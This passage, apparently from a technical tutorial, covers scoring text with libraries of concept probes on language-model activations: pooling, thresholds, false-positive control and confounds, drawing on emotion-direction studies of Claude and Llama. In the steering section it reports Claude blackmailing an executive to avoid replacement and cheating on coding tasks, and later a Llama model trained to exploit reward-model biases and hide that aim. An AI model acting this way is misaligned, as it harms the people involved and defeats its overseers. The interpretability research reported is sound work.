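The maximum score tends to rise with the length of the text. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, and the tokens are independent, then a text of ten tokens has a 1% chance of a false match and a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller, but a threshold set on single sentences will still produce too many false matches on whole documents. One compromise is to average the scores within each sentence and use the highest sentence average.

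Hazenoot and colleagues tested how well pooled scores reflect how much of a paragraph is about a concept. They built artificial paragraphs of ten sentences, varying how many were about an environmental, social or governance topic. The rank correlation between this number and the score was 0.82–0.93 for probes that used the mean, and 0.61–0.89 for probes that used whichever kind of pooling had been most accurate on single sentences. The best pooling for detecting a concept in a sentence is therefore not always the best for measuring how much of a paragraph is about it. Real paragraphs may be harder, since their sentences depend on one another.

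Some researchers pool the activations before scoring them. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages the activations of all the tokens at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B. For a linear classifier, this gives the same result as averaging the scores. Taking the maximum before scoring, however, can give a different result from taking it afterward. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the classifier's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the tokens score 1.8 and 2.4, so the maximum score is 2.4. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (3, 3), which scores 4.2, although no token in the text has that activation.

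### Position, format and chat markers

An activation reflects only the text up to its own token, so scores near the start of a text are less reliable. If we cut a novel into chunks and one chunk begins "She had wanted it for years", the activations for that sentence can't reflect what "it" is or who has it now. We can avoid most of this problem by overlapping the chunks and ignoring the scores from the start of each one. A 20-word message may be too short for us to ignore any scores, and a classifier trained on the later parts of long stories may work badly on it.

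The wording around the text also affects accuracy. Adding a definition helped the governance probes that Hazenoot and colleagues trained, and directions from recursive feature machines were even more sensitive to wording. Their accuracy varied by 7 to 9 percentage points across the seven formats that the researchers tried. Just replacing "Answer:" at the end with "Reason step-by-step. Final answer:" changed their accuracy by up to 5.6 points on the largest model. The researchers retrained the classifiers for each format, so someone who trains a classifier on one format and applies it to another could lose more accuracy.

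Chat transcripts contain short markers of whose turn it is, and the scores at these markers can differ greatly from those on the words just before them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) measured emotion scores in eight conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average scores over Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores on the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and 0.59 with the scores on the punctuation mark that ended the user's message. The scores at these two positions were almost unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.11. Scores on the user's own words are therefore a better guide to how the user feels, because those on the colon mostly reflect the tone of the coming reply.

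### Anthropic's 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues did the most detailed study of applying a library of this kind to new text. The 171 emotion words include "envious", "jealous" and "resentful". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as two siblings inheriting their grandmother's house, for a total of 205,200 stories.

The stories for every emotion covered the same topics, so a direction for envy could not simply be a direction for a topic such as inheritance. In the prompt, the researchers also told Claude to convey the emotion through means such as actions, dialogue and thoughts, and never to use its name or a direct synonym. They read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the emotion was there.

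They then averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they averaged these results over its stories and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. This removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about people. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

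Finally, the researchers removed components found in neutral text from the emotion directions. Claude wrote dialogues in which a person asks an AI for facts or practical help and neither expresses any feeling. The researchers applied principal component analysis to the activations for these dialogues and removed enough components to explain half of the variance. This reduced the fluctuations between neighbouring tokens but did not change the main findings.

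#### What subtracting the mean does

Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text instead of the average across emotions. Unlike in Claude, the directions for opposite emotions such as happy and sad did not have a negative cosine similarity in any of the small models tested.

A small example shows why this difference may come from the methods and not the models. Suppose that, relative to neutral text, happy stories average (5, 1) and sad stories average (5, −1). The first number reflects what all emotional stories share. These two directions have a similarity of 0.92. If we subtract their mean, (5, 0), we get (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Subtracting the mean across emotions makes the directions add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative similarities. Which pairs do is still informative, and in Claude they included joy and sadness.

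Anthropic's "envious" direction measures envy relative to other emotions. It was not trained to separate envious text from text with no emotion, such as a tax form, and a score of zero has no special meaning for such text.

The 171 scores are also far from independent. Two dimensions, running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to intense, account for 41% of the variance among the directions. A passage that scores high for "terrified" will probably also score high for "afraid" and "panicked", and these shouldn't count as three separate findings. The researchers sorted the directions into ten clusters, which put "envious" and "jealous" with "ashamed" and "lonely", and "resentful" with "angry" and "hostile". A library like this might therefore help settle whether Mara is envious or only resentful, though nobody has tested it on cases that close.

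#### Documents, scenarios and doses

The researchers first applied the directions to large collections of documents and chats outside the training data. The highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotions. This is encouraging but, as with features labelled from their strongest examples, it provides little evidence about the lower-scoring ones.

The researchers next wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog had died that morning after fourteen years, and in another, the user's daughter had just taken her first steps. They measured the scores at the colon before Claude's reply. The intended emotions generally had high scores, so the directions detect more than words like "sad" and "happy".

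However, the score for "loving" rose on all 12 messages, including one from a user whose coworker had taken credit for their work and one from a user whose home was being broken into. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this reflects Claude's tendency to give caring replies. In the eight conversations described above, the score was also consistently higher at the colon than at the end of the user's message. Treating the scores at the colon as a description of the user would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that the burglary victim felt loving.

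Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes another test, which varied only the number X in messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose increased from safe to dangerous, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell. Since only the number changed, the scores must depend on what the dose means in context, or at least on the size of the number.

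A variant of this test separates the situation from the speaker's feelings. The user is delighted that the pain is gone, and has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The score for "terrified" was higher with the larger dose, even on the user's cheerful words, but only in the later layers. Early layers also gave similar scores to statements that the speaker was or was not feeling an emotion. In the later layers, the score for the negated emotion fell to almost zero. A classifier on an early layer could therefore label "I'm not angry" as anger.

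#### Whose emotion the score reflects

The emotion directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current words and the ones about to follow, and do not persistently track any one character's state. If a text says that one person is calm and another is afraid, and later refers to the calm person as "her", the score for "calm" rises at that word. When Claude writes a story, the scores follow the character's emotions and may then return to those of Claude's own replies. Averaging the scores over a whole conversation can therefore mix the emotions of several people.

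The researchers looked for a direction that did track a speaker's emotion throughout. They generated dialogues in which a character's emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or unrelated to the conversation, and trained a logistic regression to identify the emotion from 15 possibilities. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they applied the classifier to ordinary documents, its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion. It had probably learned patterns specific to the generated dialogues, which a test on held-out examples from the same source would not have revealed.

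Researchers found two separate sets of directions for conversations, one for the speaker's emotion and one for the other person's. The two directions for the same emotion were almost at right angles, so a classifier for the speaker's emotion gives little information about the other person's. Neither set was specific to either participant, and replacing Claude and the user with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar directions.

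Hidden emotions had another set of directions. One, trained on dialogues where someone hides their anger, matched passages where someone denies being angry or says "it's okay". When users criticised Claude and Claude replied calmly, this direction scored high but the ordinary "angry" direction didn't. Searching for matches to the "angry" direction will therefore miss many cases where the context implies anger that nobody expresses.

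#### Adding the directions to Claude's activations

To find out whether the directions affect Claude's choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from helping with poetry to planning a terrorist attack, and had Claude choose one from every pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rise with each win and fall with each loss. Being trusted with something important had a rating of 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and defrauding elderly people 583. Claude tended to prefer activities with a high score for "blissful" (a correlation of 0.71) and reject those with a high score for "hostile" (−0.74).

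They then added emotion directions to the activations on the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's preference score by an average of 212, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time against an equally rated alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time after adding "blissful" and about 15% after adding "hostile". Across 35 emotions, those whose scores correlated most strongly with preference also tended to have the largest steering effects, with a correlation of 0.85.

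Part of this effect may occur because the added direction damages the description of the activity. The direction was added at a strength of 0.5, meaning it was half as long as a typical activation. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people with "blissful" added at that strength, Claude wrote about making someone's day brighter and did not mention fraud. At a strength of 0.3, it still described the fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming".

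The scores for "blissful" and "hostile" predicted preferences about equally well throughout the model, but adding the directions had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Being able to detect a concept well at a layer therefore doesn't mean that changing it there will have much effect.

Much weaker steering changed more serious behaviour. In one test, an AI email assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

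The same two directions affected cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one of these transcripts, the researchers saw no sign of desperation in the text, which supports the case for reading activations as well as words. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with users inappropriately, while subtracting them made it harsher.

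Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" without claiming that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether the patterns function enough like human emotions to justify the term.

### The same method on Llama 3.1 8B

Anthropic has not released Claude's activations, so other researchers can't check these results directly. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. Hong used the same number of stories, calculated the directions in the same way, and took the scores from layer 21 of 32. Generating the stories took about 16 hours on two graphics cards, so a small research group could do this too.

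Hong's list of emotions apparently differed from Anthropic's, since Hong names "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted" among the emotions most closely related to preference, and none of these is on Anthropic's list. Hong chose this model because it did best in a smaller trial of several open models, so others might do worse.

Detection worked fairly well. In 9 of the 12 scenarios, the intended emotion had the highest score of the 12 emotions tested. To check the effect of numbers, Hong used six messages like the one about Tylenol and four emotions, and 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction. The emotion scores also predicted the model's preferences about as well as in Claude, but steering had almost no effect, and what effect there was went the wrong way:

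| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with preference, pleasant emotion | 0.71 (blissful) | 0.70 (content) |
| Correlation with preference, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Effect of adding the pleasant emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Effect of adding "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between the steering effects and the correlations with preference, 35 emotions | 0.85 | −0.96 |

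Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, saying that Llama's range of Elo scores is 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But this compares Claude's scores for individual activities with Llama's averages over groups of activities. Llama's scores for individual activities ranged from about 400 to 1,600. That is roughly half of Claude's range, too small a difference to explain why the effect of a pleasant emotion was 46 times smaller in Llama.

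A more likely reason is the choice of layer. Hong added the directions only at layer 21, two thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues added them at several middle layers because they had found little effect on preferences at other layers. They don't specify the exact layers in their main text, so this was an easy detail to get wrong. Repeating the test at layers 12 to 18, for example, would show whether the layer is the reason.

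A correlation of −0.96 is too strong to be noise, so the reversed sign needs a different explanation. Hong proposes that adding a pleasant emotion makes Llama reject unsafe and unpleasant activities more firmly, and that these losses outweigh the gains for other activities. The smaller trial gives this some support, because it used the same model but only four of the eight groups of activities, leaving out the unsafe ones, and all ten emotions tested had the expected effect. Adding "grateful" raised preferences by 0.5 in the smaller trial and lowered them by 4.5 in the full study, although the emotion directions in the two studies were very similar. An average over all activities is therefore a poor summary of how steering affects this model.

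Other experiments make it unlikely that Llama lacks usable emotion directions. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) added such directions to the same model while it responded to 80 scenarios per emotion, and the responses became more emotional as the steering strength increased. Jeong steered nine smaller models, and a separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that directions computed from images also raised a model's probability for the matching emotion and lowered it for the others on average. All three studies tested how models express or recognize emotions, and steering may affect this differently from how it affects choices between activities.

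Scores are also hard to compare between models. Hong's plots show "cosine similarities" of up to 2, but a cosine can't exceed 1, so the values are probably dot products that Hong didn't divide by the length of the activation. This doesn't affect the ranking of emotions within a scenario, because their scores would all be divided by the same length. But it means Llama's larger numbers are not evidence of stronger emotion directions. In Jeong's experiments, adding "happy" at similar relative strengths raised the "happy" score by 16 in one model and by 7,591 in another, so a threshold that works for one model can be useless for another.

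## Deciding when a score counts as a match

A concept library gives every passage a score for every concept, so one label always ranks first, even when the passage contains none of the concepts. Before we count a score as a match, we need to know how often text without the concept scores at least as high.

### Some label always comes top

Suppose we run a library of 171 emotion classifiers on the instructions for a tax form. One emotion, perhaps "patient", will have the highest score, as one would even if the scores were random. The top score also rises with the size of the library. The table shows the median top score, in standard deviations above average, for a passage that contains none of the concepts, assuming the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

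| Concepts in the library | Median top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 171 | 2.6 |
| 1,036 | 3.2 |
| 33,732 | 4.1 |

In the largest library, a top score of four standard deviations is ordinary for an irrelevant passage, so it is not strong evidence of a match. Correlations between concepts lower the expected top score, but real scores often have longer tails than a bell curve, which raises it.

Raw scores also differ between concepts for reasons unrelated to the passage. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated part of Anthropic's emotion study on Gemma-2-27B, a base model trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. On 12 scenarios that each implied an emotion, the intended emotion never had the highest raw score, apparently because each emotion's direction had its own large offset. Subtracting each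 emotion's average score over the 12 scenarios put the intended emotion in the top 15 of 171 every time. Random scores would rank it that high about 9% of the time in each scenario. But Hollowell chose this correction after the planned test had failed, and so treats the result as a clue rather than a finding.

The usual way to make concepts comparable is to standardise each score s:

z = (s − μ) / σ

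Here μ and σ are the concept's average score and standard deviation on a reference set of texts. Scherbakov and colleagues standardize scores this way before comparing concepts, using a different reference set for each analysis. For a coding agent working through a task, the reference set is the agent's own output during that task. A high z for "fear" then means that the fear score is well above its average for the task, though it could still be low compared with ordinary text.

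### A background sample for each threshold

To set thresholds for a whole library, we can use the following procedure:

1. Collect a background sample of ordinary passages with the same format and length as the new text.
2. Score every passage for every concept, with the same pooling that we will use later.
3. For each concept, remove the passages that really contain it.
4. Choose the false positive rate we can accept, and set the threshold so that only this share of the remaining passages exceeds it.
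5. Measure the false positive rate again on fresh passages, and recall on fresh positive examples.

With 10,000 background passages and an acceptable rate of 1%, the 100 highest scores pass the threshold. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to catch a model's errors, sets one of its thresholds this way, at the 99th percentile of scores on error-free samples. It scores each sample only with probes that were not trained on it. Training lowers the scores of negative examples, so a threshold based on the training examples would be too low.

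Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate requires a large sample. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, sets its thresholds using 80,000 documents written by people. It sets a threshold only if the expected number of false positives in that sample is at least 25, so the lowest rate it can target is 25 in 80,000, or about 0.03%.

A threshold can also fail on text that differs from the background sample. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text. For one of the models tested, a threshold based on the model's own unmarked text wrongly flagged about 0.9% of such text, but 4.7% of text written by people. To correct this, the paper computes a threshold for each of four sources and uses the highest. For a concept library, the sources might be news, fiction, chat and code. Using the highest threshold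 lowers recall on the sources that could have used a lower one.

### Precision in a library of 33,732 concepts

Suppose that a passage contains 10 of the 33,732 concepts in a library the size of Atlas, and that every classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The passage then gets

0.9 × 10 = 9 true matches

0.01 × 33,722 ≈ 337 false matches

and precision is 9/346, or 2.6%. AxBench's F1 scores already fell sharply when only 1% of the passages were positive, and here only 0.03% of the concepts are present.

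| False positive rate | False matches per passage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 337 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 34 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 3.4 | 73% |
| 0.003% | 1 | 90% |

The table uses a fixed recall of 90%, but raising the threshold also removes true matches. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues already missed more than half of the high-stakes conversations.

#### Confirming such a low rate

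If a classifier's false positive rate is p, the chance of no false match in n passages without the concept is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. To confirm a rate below 0.003%, we therefore need to test about 100,000 such passages and find no false matches. A watermark detector in *TANGO* (2026) raised no false alarms on 500 texts, but by a slightly stricter formula this shows only that its false positive rate is below 0.74%. At that rate, our library could still produce 250 false matches per passage.

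The test is also hard to pass. A classifier whose true rate of false matches is 0.003% has only a 5% chance of producing none in 100,000 passages. To pass nine times out of ten, a classifier would need a rate of about 0.0001%. Under the *IdeaLens* rule of 25 expected false positives, a single error matters less, but the test would need over 800,000 passages.

We can use the same sample for every concept in the library, since most passages lack most concepts, but for each concept we have to find the passages that do contain it. If passages contain 10 concepts on average, an average concept is present in about 30 of 100,000 passages. Suppose we skip the third step above and set the threshold so that only the top 0.003% of the sample, which is three passages, count as matches. Even if all three contain the concept, recall is at most 10%, because the other 27 score below the threshold.

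Checking about 30 high-scoring passages for each concept would take about a million checks. A language model could make them, but its mistakes would affect the thresholds. Checking 300 random matches from the whole library takes much less work. If 270 are correct, precision is 90%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. This is an average for the library, so a few classifiers could still be wrong almost every time.

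#### Half of the highest-scoring texts

Scherbakov and colleagues tested precision at a high threshold under realistic conditions. For each side of their 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts out of 128,000 chats or web passages. A language model then checked the words around the strongest scores. It found a clear expression of the concept in only 49–54% of the texts, although the same kind of directions had separated held-out stories almost perfectly.

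A label on a text in the top 0.1% of scores was wrong about half the time, partly because some concepts are rare. If only 20 of the 128,000 texts contain a concept, at most 20 of the top 128 can be correct. Specialised contrasts, such as safe memory access versus memory errors in code, had the fewest confirmed examples. The standard was still fairly generous, because the judge was told which concept to look for and one clear phrase was enough for a text to count.

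### Correcting for many tests

The background sample also gives each score a p-value, which is the chance that a passage without the concept would score at least as high. If k of n negative passages score at least as high, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Testing every concept at the usual 5% level would give about 1,686 false matches per passage.

Méloux and colleagues show what happens without a correction for multiple tests. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and correlated sentiment with each main direction of variation in every layer. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers expect a standard correction to remove these. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because even a random network preserves information about which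 words are present. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this problem, and the right comparison is between the trained network and a random one.

#### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of a false match in a passage below 5% when testing 33,732 concepts, we count a concept as a match only if its p-value is below 0.05/33,732, or about 0.0000015. With n background passages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so no score can pass unless we have at least about 675,000 background passages.

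The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead. This is the average share of matches that are false. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th with kq/m, where q is the acceptable share. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and accept it and all the smaller ones. Here is an invented example with ten concepts and a level of 10% for both methods:

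| Concept | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resentment | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Inheritance | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Envy | 0.031 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Property | 0.210 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The other five p-values are higher. Under Bonferroni, only "family" counts as a match. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the first four labels count, because the fourth p-value, 0.031, is below its limit of 0.04. These four include "resentment", even though its p-value is above its own limit.

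In a library of 33,732 concepts, the limit for ten matches at a level of 10% is 10 × 0.1/33,732, or 0.003%. This is the same false positive rate as before, since nine true matches and one false one give a precision of 90%. Benjamini–Hochberg makes the limit depend on how many concepts seem to be present, so the limit is looser for a passage with many strong scores.

#### Correlated concepts

Bonferroni remains valid when concepts are correlated, but it can be much too strict. If all 171 emotion classifiers always gave the same score, they would amount to one test, and there would be no need to divide by 171. Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps its guarantee if the scores tend to rise and fall together. A version of it that holds for any pattern of correlation divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for our library.

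Correlation doesn't change the average of 337 false matches per passage, but it makes them cluster, so one passage might have 20 and another 2,000. The clusters can be large because the directions in a library overlap substantially. In one of the models that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, half of the combined squared length of 1,036 concept directions lies along four shared directions. Hollowell listed the 20 highest-scoring places in a large collection of texts for each of 16 fear-related emotions. These 320 entries had only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. A reader who saw all 16 labels on a passage might mistake them for 16 independent pieces of evidence, though they mostly come from the same measurement.

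*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method designed for correlated features. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature counts only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a sufficient margin. Of 512 SAE features tested for a link to sentiment, 129 passed at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them may be false. The 10% rate is guaranteed only if the copies are realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve approximation, which fits poorly if the features are zero on most texts.

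### Significance and size of effect

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of examples, so with enough examples, a tiny difference can be highly significant. For example, an independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that developers had trained to exploit biases in the model that scores its answers, and to conceal this aim. The researcher took 3,573 prompts, each with one response that concealed the aim and one that confessed it, averaged the activations over each response, and computed the values of 65,536 SAE features.

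The study reports that 43 features passed a Bonferroni limit of 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Only 54 had p-values below 0.001. This is fewer than the 66 we would expect by chance if all the features had been active, so most of them probably never were. The 43 can't easily be chance results, but the differences are small:

| Feature | Difference in average value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
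| 6725 | 0.0122 | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The feature with the smaller difference has a much smaller p-value because its values vary less. With this many responses, though, that p-value corresponds to a gap of only about 0.27 standard deviations. If the values follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.58, so the feature would be nearly useless for deciding whether a single response conceals something. A feature with an AUROC of just 0.53 could pass the same Bonferroni limit.

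When the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of responses, the signal disappeared. Both responses follow the same prompt, so most of the averaged text is the same for both. If the response makes up a tenth of the conversation, a difference of 0.04 shrinks to about 0.004, while the variation between prompts remains. A paired test would cancel that variation by comparing the two responses to each prompt. The researcher describes the test as paired, but the published code runs an unpaired one, which may have contributed to the loss of signal.

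The labels also need care. Feature 6725 was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 on praise for the user's question. On the same texts, a version of the model without the deceptive training still showed half as large a difference for feature 53054. These features passed the correction, which shows that they differ between the two sets of responses, but not that they detect concealment.

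### Random directions as a comparison

A background sample shows whether a passage's score is unusual for one direction. Random directions help with a different problem, which is that some results would look impressive for any direction at all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an example from the 2021 study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. People looked at the sentences with the highest scores and reported whether they saw a pattern:

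| Source of the sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| 25 individual coordinates of BERT's activations | 80% |
| 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 random sets of sentences | 14% |

Sentences that score high along any given direction tend to resemble one another, so a recognisable theme in the top examples is not evidence that the direction has a special role in the model.

The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares each concept direction with 10 random ones. Even if the concept direction beats all 10, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single concept therefore can't reach the 5% level, which requires at least 19 random directions.

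For some tests, random directions are also too easy to beat. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096 with any given direction, so the two are usually almost at right angles. *Geometric Evolution Maps* removes a direction from the activations and measures how much this reduces the separation between texts with and without a concept. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the separation by 66% on average, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the direction for a closely related concept might also have reduced it a lot, and would have been a more demanding comparison.

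*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that passing such a test can mean little. It labels an SAE feature with a word if that word is more than four times as common after the feature's activations as it is overall. All 16 artificial features failed this test, including the random directions. But removing a real feature that passed worsened predictions of its word more than other predictions in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control features. Some of the other 55% may have had effects too small to detect.

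### Emotion directions on natural text

In a September 2026 replication, Hollowell compared a whole library of directions with random directions on natural text. Hollowell followed Anthropic's procedure using new stories written by Claude, took the directions from layer 31 of 46 in Gemma, and applied them to 47,274 documents containing 25.1 million tokens.

The overall arrangement of the emotions was similar to Claude's. The main dimension had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The second had a correlation of 0.67 with ratings of intensity, compared with 0.66. But this result held only in later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

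#### Where the scores peak

For each emotion, Hollowell found the token with the highest score in the collection. For 90 of the 171 emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". In 36 cases it was a digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a set of chats. A patent for a combustion engine was among the highest-scoring passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

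Hollowell then ran 200 random directions through the same procedure. They peaked on tokens without conceptual content 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion directions. Much of the problem therefore comes from looking at extreme scores on these texts, whichever direction is used.

The emotion directions did better than the random ones by 14.5 percentage points. That gap would be about 2.9 standard errors if the 171 directions were independent, but they are far from independent, since eight of the ten in the joy family peaked on the same token. If the 171 are equivalent to fewer than about 57 independent directions, the gap is not significant at the 5% level. Other researchers can't recompute these figures from the published files alone, because Hollowell could not redistribute the texts.

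Another check looked at the 20 top documents for each emotion. The emotion's name appeared in 148 of these documents, and the score peaked on that word in only 9 of them, or 6.1%. That rate is better than it sounds, because the documents average 1,150 tokens, and a random token would land on a word that occurs once only about 0.1% of the time. We should also expect many peaks to come after the word, where the activation can reflect more of the situation.

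#### What survived the control

Hollowell concludes that the directions find emotional passages but often peak on the wrong token within them. This seems plausible, but Hollowell did not count how many of the top passages were emotional, and reports that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" were not.

For every emotion, the average score on its own stories was at least 1.01 standard deviations above the average on natural text, with a median of 2.08. "Playful" was highest at 3.86, while "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" were below 1.2, perhaps because mild distress is common in ordinary text. High scores on these stories are expected, since the directions come from them. If scores on natural text follow a bell curve, a false positive rate of 0.003% requires a threshold of 4.0 standard deviations, which is higher than any emotion's average on its own stories. Single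 tokens can't reliably reach that threshold, though averaging over passages would reduce the spread and might help.

Hollowell also reports that emotions with similar directions have similar scores on natural text, with a correlation of 0.907 across all pairs. Most of this correlation probably follows from arithmetic, because two nearly parallel directions give nearly the same score to any activation. The right comparison would be random directions with the same angles between them, which Hollowell did not test.

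### Three grades of match

The word "match" can stand for claims of different strength, so it helps to state which one the evidence supports:

| Grade | Requirement | What we can then say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Above background | The score exceeds a threshold with a known false positive rate on fresh text | The passage scores unusually high for envy |
| 2. Correct | A reader who applies the written definition also finds the concept | The passage expresses envy |
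| 3. Distinct | The scores of the nearest neighbouring concepts do not explain the score | The score points to envy in particular |

Each grade includes the requirements of the ones above it. For the second grade, the reader should also see passages that did not match, without knowing which are which, so that the label doesn't suggest the answer.

The third grade matters because related concepts can have very similar directions. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy, compared with a median of 0.163 between warmth and the other concepts. They warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which identifies the hidden state that produced a text, requires a state to exceed a threshold and outscore every other candidate. This works if only one state can be right,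 but a passage can express both envy and resentment, and the rule would accept at most one of them.

An alternative is to check whether a concept scores higher than its neighbour's score would predict. If z₁ and z₂ are the standardised scores of the concept and its neighbour, and ρ is the correlation between their scores on background text, we compute

(z₁ − ρz₂) / √(1 − ρ²)

A result of 2 means that the score is two standard deviations higher than expected from the neighbour alone.

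This passage and its scores are invented: "Mara hated that her sister had inherited the house. She had wanted it since she was nine, and most evenings she drove past to see which windows were lit." For each concept, at most 3 of 100,000 negative passages pass the threshold.

| Concept | Raw score | z | Negative passages scoring as high | Fits the definition | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1,072 | Yes | None |
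| Resentment | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Envy | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0 | Yes | 3 |
| House prices | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1 | No | 1 |
| Legal language | 1.4 | 1.1 | 13,567 | No | None |

"Family" has the highest raw score but does not count as a match, because many passages without families score as high on it. The passage is about two sisters, so "family" should have matched. "House prices" passes its threshold and incorrectly counts as a match.

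Suppose envy and resentment scores have a correlation of 0.8 on background text, and we decided in advance to require a result of at least 2. For envy, the result is (5.0 − 0.8 × 4.3)/0.6 = 2.6, so resentment doesn't explain the envy score. For resentment, it is (4.3 − 0.8 × 5.0)/0.6 = 0.5, so the resentment score is about what envy alone would produce. The reader may still be right that Mara is resentful, but the resentment score adds little evidence for it beyond the envy score. The formula assumes that the correlation is the same for extreme scores as for ordinary ones, so a classifier trained to separate envy from resentment would be a better test.

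The grade also depends on which neighbours the library contains. If the library had a "jealousy" classifier with a z of 4.8 and a correlation of 0.95 with envy, the result for envy would be only 1.4. Envy would drop to the second grade, and the most specific label the scores support would be "envy or jealousy".

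## Testing for cues that merely accompany the concept

A background sample shows how rare a high score is, but not which property of the text produced it. If most of the envious passages in the training data are in the first person and most of the others are in the third, a classifier can do well by detecting the word "I". Statisticians call such a property a confound. A confound can also be the topic, vocabulary, length or style of the text, or some habit of the language model that wrote the examples. Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal the confound, because they come from the same source and share it.

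### Reversing the cue

Suppose an envy classifier adds 1 to a passage's score if the passage contains envy and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. It also adds 1 if the passage is in the first person and subtracts 1 if it is in the third. Other properties of the text shift the score at random, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the classifier counts any score above zero as a match.

| Passage | Average score | Share matched |
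|---|---|---|
| Envy, first person | 2 | 95% |
| Envy, third person | 0 | 50% |
| No envy, first person | 0 | 50% |
| No envy, third person | −2 | 5% |

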